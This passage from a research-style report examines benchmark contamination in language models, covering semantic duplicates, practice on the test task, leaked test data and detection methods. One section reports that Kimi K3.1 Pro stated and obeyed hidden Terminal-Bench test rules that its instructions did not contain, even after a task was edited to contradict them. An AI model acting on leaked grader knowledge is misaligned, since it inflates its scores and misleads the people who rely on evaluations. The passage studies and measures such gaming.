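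This problem affects results for the single closest match less. By that measure, 90% of MBPP problems had a duplicate, compared with only 28% of CodeForces problems. The MBPP result is therefore reliable, but the true figure for CodeForces could be much lower or higher than 76%.

Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, which limits how much inflation the duplicates can cause.

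### Why the choice of detector matters

The usual filters remove almost none of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the methods that several developers have published for cleaning training data, and ran them on the pairs that they had confirmed as duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (shared runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
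| GPT-4 (shared runs of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A developer could apply all of these filters, truthfully report that it had removed test questions from its data, and still train on hundreds of versions of each MBPP exercise.

The choice of detector can therefore change which subject looks most exposed. Under exact matching, code looked almost clean compared with general knowledge. *Infini-gram mini* found at most 1.8% of MBPP, against 27.7% of MMLU in DCLM. A semantic search finds duplicates of all of MBPP, which moves code from last in the ranking to first or tied for first.

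It may only be a tie, because Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for a knowledge test such as MMLU. Their definition would probably give a very high figure for such a test too, because any text that states a fact is enough to answer a question about it. That would be ordinary learning rather than contamination, as with the treaty date in an encyclopedia.

The same doubt applies to MBPP. Flattening a list is common in Python, so a large collection of code would contain many functions that do it even if MBPP didn't exist. The 100% figure therefore partly reflects how elementary the exercises are. Deciding whether this coverage distorts the score requires knowing how it affects a model's performance on MBPP and on other tests.

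### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model on duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves. For each benchmark, they also gave the model a control test of a related skill: another set of detective stories for MuSR, the school science test ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and the Python test HumanEval for MBPP.

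The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. For MuSR, they kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story around it, and in some versions they also changed the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded each exercise and wrote a different Python solution.

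The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuSR row for semantic duplicates uses the most heavily altered stories, and the ZebraLogic row uses paraphrases.

| Test | Trained on | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
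| | Semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The model improved by more than 20 points on MuSR stories it had never seen, as much as on those it had seen, so memory of particular answers cannot explain the gain. The model had learned how to solve MuSR mysteries with the help of worked solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but its score on the other detective stories barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

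Training on texts that were only close in meaning to the test items did not produce the same gains. MuSR and MBPP scores stayed roughly the same, and the ZebraLogic score fell to 22.9%. Evidently, material on the right topic is not enough, and the model has to be trained on the problem itself.

The evidence that the gains don't carry over is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control test for MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice on logic grids to help with those. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

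In the MBPP experiment, by contrast, training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on either half of MBPP. Each HumanEval score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it does not look shallow. The new solutions also had a comment explaining each line of code, which may have taught the model something general about writing Python. So in the subject with the most semantic duplicates, the best available evidence suggests that training on them builds some real skill.

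Exact duplicates of MBPP, by contrast, raised scores on the seen half by 16.6 points and on the unseen half by only 2.4, while HumanEval scores fell. That looks much more like memorization. Two models with equally high MBPP scores could therefore differ greatly in programming ability, depending on which kind of duplicate they had trained on.

### The effect at realistic rates

In those experiments, the duplicates made up all of the training material. To see what a more realistic dose would do, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how common duplicates are in practice. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP exercise were true duplicates:

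0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples

At that rate, a dataset of 2 million examples, the size of Olmo 3's main post-training set, would contain about 800 versions of each exercise.

The researchers then trained two versions of each of three models. The comparison version trained on 10,000 ordinary post-training examples, and the other trained on the same set with 500 examples replaced by reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, the versions trained on the mysteries scored higher on the unseen half than the comparison versions, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because its comparison version got worse, falling from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The Qwen results do not have this problem, because their comparison versions improved over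 their starting scores.

The dose is realistic for each item but not for MuSR, because the researchers took the rate from elementary Python exercises and applied it to a kind of murder mystery they had not found in Olmo 3's data. They applied it to 125 items at once, so MuSR mysteries made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows what would happen if such mysteries were as common in training data as elementary Python exercises are, not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

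Models get unintended practice on the kinds of problems that programmers write out every day, but they get practice on an artificial kind of puzzle only if a developer makes more of them. This difference between subjects matters for capability comparisons.

### Training on the test task

The formula for inflation used so far, c·m·(1 − p), covers only exposed items, so it misses the gain on unseen MuSR mysteries. Let g be the accuracy that practice on a kind of task adds to exposed and unexposed items alike, and let p now stand for accuracy without that practice. Then:

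observed score = p + g + c·m·(1 − p − g)

For the model trained on exact duplicates of MuSR, p is 66%, g is about 21 points and the last term is close to zero.

The estimated performance gain does not capture this kind of improvement. In this experiment, half of MuSR was exposed, and the model scored 87.6% on all items and 87.3% on clean items. The estimated gain is the difference, 0.3 points, although training on the duplicates had added 21.6 points. A small estimated gain rules out much memorization of the flagged items, but it does not show how much a model has practised for the test.

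The score still fairly measures skill at mysteries of this type, but most of the model's recent improvement is not evidence of better general reasoning.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this kind of preparation "training on the test task". It includes learning to pick a letter in a multiple-choice test, to write the final answer where the scoring program checks for it, and to follow the steps for a familiar kind of problem. It is not cheating, since developers want their models to be good at common tasks. It becomes a problem in comparisons when some models have had much more of it than others, or when models have had much more of it in some subjects than in others.

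If no items are exposed, the gain from an older model (1) to a newer one (2) has two parts:

observed gain = (p₂ − p₁) + (g₂ − g₁)

In these terms, the newer models' leads on MMLU and GSM8K, which disappeared once all models had practised equally, were differences in g.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar pattern in models trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that various teams had trained further. The teams reported that these versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After Wang and Heckel gave every model the same practice on the test task, the average gap almost vanished.

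The base model seems to have already had most of the ability and needed to learn how to apply it to the test. It is less likely that the practice itself taught the model to reason, which would mean the comparison erased a real difference, because Wang and Heckel gave it very little new information. They gave it one problem with its answer, then trained it using its own most common answer as the correct one. However, versions that had learned from the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage, so some of the further training did more than familiarize models with the task.

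Wang and Heckel also tested models on clinical decision-making, which requires working out a diagnosis from a patient's history, examination and test results. Base models did badly at first, but after practice they were about as accurate as human doctors. The original scores greatly understated the models' ability in medicine. Unequal practice can therefore distort a comparison of subjects both by raising the score in mathematics and by leaving ability in medicine hidden.

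### Why mathematics and code get more practice

Much of this practice comes from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. This requires a quick and reliable way to decide which attempts succeeded. A program can do this in mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one, and in coding by running the model's code and checking the results.

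A history essay or a legal argument has no such check. A developer has to pay experts to grade it, which costs more, or rely on another model's judgement, which is easier to fool. Facts such as dates are easy to check, but a model that does not know a date cannot work it out by trying repeatedly. Developers therefore have good reasons to spend more of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, even if they care equally about every subject.

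The same property makes mathematics and code convenient to test. GSM8K scores a final number and MBPP runs the model's code, so reinforcement learning in these subjects trains a model under much the same scoring rule as the benchmark. A model that has learned to write good historical essays gets no similar advantage on a multiple-choice history test.

Developers' descriptions of recent models fit this account. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes how the company, which makes a code editor, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. The training data included trillions of tokens recording how Cursor's users and their AI agents work on software. For reinforcement learning, engineers specified problems and a way to verify each solution, and groups of AI agents built the full training tasks. Many of the problems had to be too hard for even the best existing models.

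Cursor also says that it made the mixture broader than its previous model's, which specialized in coding, by adding science and engineering tasks, research papers and other knowledge work. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, similarly ran reinforcement learning across hundreds of task domains at once, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), which describes its model of that name. The imbalance between subjects may therefore be shrinking. But a count of domains does not show how a developer divided its computing power among them, and Cursor does not give percentages.

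The balance of post-training matters even though the datasets are small. Olmo 3's three post-training sets contain about 2 million example answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Together they are less than 0.1% of the size of the pretraining data. A few hundred well-chosen examples can therefore be a noticeable share of a model's post-training data, even though they are a negligible share of all its training data.

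A small amount of practice can raise a model's score on command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on jobs they complete by typing commands into a computer. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates new tasks of this kind, each with instructions, a working environment, a reference solution and a hidden checking program. They made 1,535 tasks, had a stronger model attempt them, and trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 2,852 records of the stronger model's work. The trained model's score rose by 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.85% on version 2.1.

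Zou and colleagues compare their data with that of nine other systems that produce practice tasks for the command line. A benchmark in a subject where answers are harder to check is unlikely to attract that much effort. Yet the practice seems to have helped with more than Terminal-Bench, since the model improved on all 12 benchmarks the team tried, including tests of office automation and general reasoning. As with MBPP and HumanEval, practice in a subject that uses code carried over to other tests, so it would be wrong to discount all of the recent improvement in coding as narrow preparation.

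### ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data

Developers sometimes include the test itself in post-training by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, with their solutions, in the dataset the Olmo team used for reinforcement learning. Among puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. The team had reported Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score as a measure of its ability, and has since corrected the error.

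The copies came to around 500 of the 169,000 prompts, or 0.3%. Someone reading a random sample of the dataset would probably not have noticed them.

The copies seem to have had a modest effect on the score. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after the third, the stage with the copies. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last increase of 4.5 points to the copies. But the second stage added 10.4 points and they found no duplicates in it, so some of the last increase may also have been real improvement.

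If the copies accounted for all 4.5 points, the formula for inflation gives a value for m, the chance that exposure turns a wrong answer into a right one:

m = 4.5 ÷ (0.495 × 71.6) ≈ 0.13

Half of the test had leaked into the training stage closest to the model's release, but the leak corrected at most about one in eight of the exposed answers that would otherwise have been wrong. The true share is lower if the rest of the training helped at all. In Singh's experiment with made-up programming tasks, this share, m, was similarly low, between 0.04 and 0.14.

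### The Cursor codebase in Grok 4.5's training data

Cursor has its own benchmark for coding agents, CursorBench. When it released Grok 4.5, it disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of the Cursor codebase, which gave the model an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear and left CursorBench out of the published results. It also removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

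This is derivative contamination in Angulo and colleagues' scheme, because the model trained on the material the test was built from rather than on the test itself. A search of the training data for CursorBench's questions could have found nothing. Cursor was unusually well placed to notice the problem because it owned the codebase, wrote the benchmark and helped to train the model. An outside developer who collected the same code would have been much less likely to notice it.

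Cursor also informed readers better by withholding the score than it would have by publishing a corrected one. It knew the model had been exposed but had no reliable value for m, so any correction would have been a guess. When Cursor later announced Grok 4.7, it reported a score of 48.6% on a newer version of the benchmark, CursorBench 4.1.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

A more troubling case comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives agents instructions for each task but hides the tests that will check their work. In November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research reported that output from Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes included rules from the hidden tests as if they had been part of the instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) summarizes their results and describes an attempt to replicate them.

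Schaeffer and Räuker found such statements in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts and in none of the attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule.

The replication used two methods. In the first, the models tried to solve the tasks, and an automatic judge looked for hidden rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in anything the models had read while working. In the second, the researchers wrote the start of the models' reasoning to get them to list the instructions they had received.

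| Method | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

In one task, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions did not mention vocal ranges, but the model listed all four ranges the hidden test checked. In another task, it considered an extra step in a calculation and thought there was a physical reason to include it, but left it out because of a prohibition that its instructions did not contain. Its submitted answer fell within the range the hidden test accepted.

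A model might guess some of these rules. Music textbooks, for example, give standard ranges for the four voices of a chorale, and a capable model might assume that a test would use them. Kimi K3 should be able to make many of the same guesses, so the comparison with it helps to check for this. A difference of nine tasks to one is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02), and the difference under the second method is much larger. A stronger model might still guess better, but that would not explain why it kept following a rule after the instructions changed to contradict it.

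The comparison also points to post-training as the likely source of the knowledge. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier describes the two as sharing the same base. If the rules had been in the pretraining data, Kimi K3's output should have reflected them too. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have trained on text that contained the tests, or it may have practised on the tasks and learned the rules from which attempts earned a reward. In the second case, a search of the training text would find no copy of the tests.

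The effect of this exposure on the model's score is harder to determine. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Maier. A model that states a hidden rule may have been able to pass without knowing the rule, and a model may also follow a rule without stating it. The results show exposure on a substantial minority of tasks but do not give a value for m.

### Score drops on MaxxBench

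Researchers can also look for overpreparation by slightly changing a familiar task. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench, which modifies 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering problems. Some changes alter the requirements, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and others alter the agent's starting code. The researchers updated the tests to match.

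DeepSWE was supposed to be a hard benchmark to contaminate. As *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains, its developer, Datacurve, drew its problems from private codebases to reduce the risk that they would already be in training data. Even so, two models did much worse on the modified tasks when the researchers behind *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions:

| Model | Original tasks | Modified tasks | Drop |
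|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* interprets the drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. That is possible, but the modified tasks may also be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent more to get wrong, and altered starting code may be more difficult to work with. Both models lost a similar proportion of their original score, 18% and 19%, as one would expect if the changes had made the tasks harder for everyone, or if both developers had prepared their models for DeepSWE to a similar degree. Telling these explanations apart would require results from a model that had not practised for DeepSWE, or people's success rates on both versions.

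## What models can recite from tests in different subjects

Outsiders can search training text for test questions only if the text is available. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) checked the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed its training data. For models like these, outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior whether it has seen the questions.

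| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A test item | The probability the model gives to its wording | Little, unless the comparison texts match in topic and date | Little |
| CoDeC | Test items, each alone and then after another item from the same test | The share of items that become less probable | Training on the test or on very similar material | No strong reliance on patterns specific to the test |
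| Question completion | The first part of a question | The model's version of the rest | Exposure to the question, if the rest is hard to guess | Little, because models cannot recite most of what they trained on |
| Masked option | A multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden | A guess at the hidden option | Exposure, if the model guesses better than on new questions | Little |
| Continuation | A few solved examples and one test question | Whatever the model writes after its answer | Exposure to other items from the test | Little |

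### Why membership inference fails

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarizes how predictable a whole text is for the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

The method assumes that texts from the training data have lower perplexity than other texts. Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and tested this assumption and two related ones on models with public training data. They took up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same source, so the two groups differed mainly in whether the model had trained on them. They measured how often a method ranked a seen text above an unseen one; guessing would score 50%. For pretraining data, the averages they highlight range from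 49% to 53%. The methods did better on some fine-tuning data, reaching 99.4% on one medical dataset.

The methods can seem to work much better when the seen and unseen texts come from different sources. One of the models, Pythia-6.9B, had an average perplexity of 13.2 on YouTube subtitles from its training data and 8.0 on scientific papers that were not in that data. A threshold of 10 would label the typical unseen paper as seen and the typical seen subtitles as unseen. When Fu and colleagues paired different sources, the results depended mainly on which source was more predictable.

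Texts written after a model's training cutoff mention new events and names, which makes them less predictable to the model than older texts. An old benchmark may therefore look "seen" next to a new one even if neither was in the training data. Comparing subjects by predictability would be especially misleading, because school arithmetic problems are more regular than historical prose whether or not a model has trained on them.

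### Comparing confidence with and without examples

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, avoid part of this problem by comparing each text with itself. Their method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), measures how probable a test item is on its own, then puts another item from the same test in front of it and measures again:

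Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

CoDeC score = share of items for which Δ(x) is below zero

An example of a test's style and format should help a model predict the next item if the test is unfamiliar, but it adds little and can disrupt recall if the model has memorized the test. On models with known training data, nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen datasets scored below 60%.

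CoDeC ranked seen datasets above unseen ones 99.9% of the time, but that figure probably overstates how well it detects exposure. The seen datasets were mostly broad collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks and news, so the two groups also differed in topic, date and variety. A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence because it kept the texts the same. Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on datasets the models had not seen before, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% every time.

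CoDeC detects both exposure to test items (c) and practice on similar ones (g) without separating the two, so a high score does not prove that the test itself was in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions, for example, also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had not seen.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* reports that Qwen2.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 100% on GSM8K's training questions and 27% on its test questions. This matches Alibaba's account that it trained on the training questions and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. The result is harder to reconcile with the MMLU experiment, where training on some questions raised the score on others. Brief, intensive fine-tuning may affect scores on a wider range of questions than including a few thousand questions in a very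 large training set does.

Most scores across more than 40 recent models were below 80%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH-500 had some of the highest scores.

The scores cannot rank subjects by exposure, because they also depend on how varied a test is. When the researchers mixed four unrelated datasets on which each model had scored below 20%, the models scored around 50% on the mixture. MMLU covers 57 subjects and GSM8K only one kind of problem, so a model could score higher on MMLU without having had more exposure to it. Comparing several models on the same test is safer but can still mislead. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at predicting ordinary text.

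### Completing MATH-500 questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given the first part of a mathematics problem could reproduce the rest word for word. From the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and then answered it correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

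The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60% of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (competition problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

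The Qwen models could complete many problems from older competitions but none from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which were released after the models. Mathematical ability would not enable a model to reproduce a question's wording, so exposure to the problems is by far the best explanation. Exposure also varied widely within mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of MATH-500 but only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

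The amount of text in the prompt affects how many problems a model can complete. Given 80% of each problem, all three models completed 4–5% of LiveMathBench and 10–17% of AIME 2025, probably because the last few words are often easy to guess. A handful of matches is therefore weak evidence of contamination, even when the prompt includes only 60% of each problem.

A low recitation rate is also weak evidence that a model wasn't exposed to a test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the problems, while the post-trained version completed 7.4%. Post-training cannot undo exposure during pretraining, but it can make a model less likely to continue a text as written. The rate was also lower for smaller Qwen3 base models, at 32.0% with 8 billion parameters and 21.8% with 4 billion. The recitation rate is therefore not an estimate of c, the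 exposed share of the test.

It also does not give m, the chance that exposure corrects a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly when given only 60% of each question, and 72.2% when given the full questions. That suggests it remembered many answers as well as the wording, though it might have solved some of the same problems without remembering the answers.

### What this did to claims about reinforcement learning

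Several studies had reported that reinforcement learning made Qwen2.5 better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. If so, models might be able to improve their reasoning without information about which answers were right. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but saw little or no benefit for Llama 3.1.

The researchers considered two explanations. Qwen might be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training, or the training might be bringing out answers it had memorized. To find out which was right, they generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps and repeated the training on those. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it made no reliable progress, and when they rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones,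 its performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues trace the MATH-500 effect to a rule in the training algorithm that limits each token's probability to between 80% and 120% of its previous value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and random rewards tend to push the probability up. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel out. Random rewards therefore reinforce tokens that the model already gives a high probability, including those in memorized answers.

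This does not prove that memory caused the whole gain. A model can also be confident because it knows how to solve a problem. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 because they were long calculations and the reward depended on how close the answer was to the correct one. New competition problems would have made a fairer comparison.

Formatting seems to account for some of the gain. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard chat format and 72.2% without it, so training that only taught the model to cope with the format could have produced a large apparent improvement. Wang and Heckel found that a little practice almost erased the gap between this base model and its further-trained versions, which is consistent with that explanation. But on any test the model had memorized, the ability that practice brought out may have been partly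 recall.

Given these results, a higher MATH-500 score for a Qwen2.5 model is poor evidence that a training method improves mathematical reasoning. The results do not count against reinforcement learning in general, since correct rewards worked on the new problems. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests and more than one model family.

### Guessing a masked option

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tests six models on 513 MMLU questions by asking them to fill in a missing wrong option. Each model saw the question, the correct answer and the other wrong options. The test uses wrong options because a good student can work out the right answer to a question but not the exact wording of a wrong one.

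On average, the models reproduced the hidden option exactly for 14.2% of questions and at least half of its words for 45.8%. In a second test, they filled in a missing word from the question itself 47.4% of the time. The paper counts success on either the half-match or the missing word as memorization, and concludes that the models had memorized 72.5% of the questions.

That figure is far too high to take as a contamination rate. The paper compares the missing-word results with random guesses from the whole vocabulary, but a fluent reader can often fill in a missing word from context. Wrong options can also be predictable. If the visible options are 2, 4 and 8, the hidden one may well be 16.

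The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a scoring problem. The model's output contained at least half the words of the hidden option for 76.6% of questions but never matched an option exactly. The paper interprets this as a distributed form of memory. A simpler explanation is that the model writes out long reasoning, which would often include half the words of a short option but would never match it exactly. In the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing, which also suggests that the scoring program misread its output.

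Testing models on new questions can show how much of this is guesswork. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies a similar test to newly written questions on machine learning and finance. Three models guessed some of the hidden options correctly, though far fewer than on existing benchmarks. Only success above the rate on new questions is evidence of exposure, and each subject needs its own baseline. The MMLU audit's half-match rate was 55.9% in STEM and 44.8% in professional subjects, but this difference could be only because numerical options are easier to guess.

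### Continuing past the answer

The completion and masked-option tests both show the model part of the item they are meant to detect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the November 2026 paper that also examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead checks whether models produce test items that were not in the prompt. The researchers gave base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. A base model will often continue with more questions in the same format. If those match other items in the test, the model has almost certainly trained on them.

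ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one OpenBookQA question and then wrote out the next 15 in order. Fourteen of them matched the test completely, including all the options and the correct answer. Because the questions came out in the test's order, the training data probably contained OpenBookQA's files and not just scattered quotations. In HumanEval, the model copied a problem's reference solution and its misspelling of "example" as "examble".

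The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, the table gives the percentage of items that each model reproduced in full, including the answer. Tencent develops Hy3 and Xiaomi develops MiMo.

| Subject | Test | ERNIE-5.5-Flash | MiMo-V2.5 | Hy3-preview | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval | 96.3 | 73.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| | MBPP | 9.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
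| Mathematics | GSM8K | 80.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Science | GPQA-Main | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SuperGPQA | <0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge | MMLU | 6.9 | 0.5 | <0.1 | <0.1 |
| Commonsense | OpenBookQA | 85.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reading | DROP | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Three of the four models recited noticeably more of HumanEval than of the other tests, although web crawls contain almost no copies of it. More than a quarter of MMLU's questions appear in DCLM, yet three of the models recited at most 0.5% of them. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and many copies of the whole file may circulate in code repositories. MMLU questions often appear one at a time on quiz sites, so a model would not learn from them what comes next in the test.

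The figures for different tests are not strictly comparable. The researchers let the models write up to 256 tokens on MMLU, 1,024 on OpenBookQA and 4,096 on GPQA, and a long law question with its options may not fit within 256. MATH-500 is a selection from a larger test, so a model could have memorized many of its problems without having seen them in that order.

Some matches are false positives. All four models reproduced 12.6–14.4% of WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences that differ by one word. A model given one sentence can often produce the other, so the researchers do not treat these matches as evidence of leakage. DROP's similar rates across all four models may have a related cause, since many of its questions share a passage.

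### Anti-Hack scores and what they miss

To see how much the scores depended on recited items, the researchers marked all of those items wrong and left the total number of items unchanged. They call the result an Anti-Hack score. Averaged over the 20 tests, it reversed ERNIE's position:

| Model | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.6 |
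| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.5 |

Over 80% of MiMo's loss came from the four code tests, mostly from HumanEval, where its score fell from 98.8% to 25.8%. ERNIE lost 96 points on HumanEval, 84 on OpenBookQA, 74 on GSM8K and 26 on GPQA. Exposure to the tests would mainly distort MiMo's apparent strength in code, but could distort ERNIE's in several subjects. The averages also include deductions for WinoGrande, which make up more than a third of the small losses for DeepSeek and Hy3.

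But giving recited items no credit treats a model as if it could not have answered any of them without help. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is p and that it recites every exposed item. Its Anti-Hack score is then:

Anti-Hack score = (1 − c) × p

The benefit from exposure, m, drops out. A model with 85% true accuracy and 80% exposure would fall to 17% even if exposure had not helped it. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell to 17.2%.

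A better indication of inflation is how well a model did on the items it did not recite. The published scores are enough to work this out for ERNIE:

| Test | Score on all items | Anti-Hack score | Score on recited items | Score on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.6 | 14.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 17.2 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2 | 32.8 | 76.1 | 50.2 |
| MMLU | 86.9 | 80.6 | 92.3 | 86.5 |

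On this evidence, exposure added about 9 points to GPQA, 5 to GSM8K and 1 or less to the other two. These gains are far smaller than the Anti-Hack deductions. GPQA had less than half the recitation rate of OpenBookQA but gained more because it had much more room for improvement, as the formula for inflation predicts. Without the gain from exposure, ERNIE's lead in graduate-level science disappears, because the other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full test.

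ERNIE would still lead overall if each model's average included only the items it had not recited. It would score about 84%, and the others between 78% and 80%. The reversal in the ranking therefore depends on the rule that gives recited items zero credit.

These estimates could still be too low, because a model may have trained on items it did not recite. HumanEval+, which uses the same questions as HumanEval but has stricter tests and some different reference solutions, is an extreme case. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but also reproduced the exact solution for only 6.1%. Its Anti-Hack score was therefore 78.7% on HumanEval+ but 3.7% on HumanEval, even though it had seen nearly all the questions in both. When the researchers required only the question to match, the HumanEval+ score fell to 1.2%.

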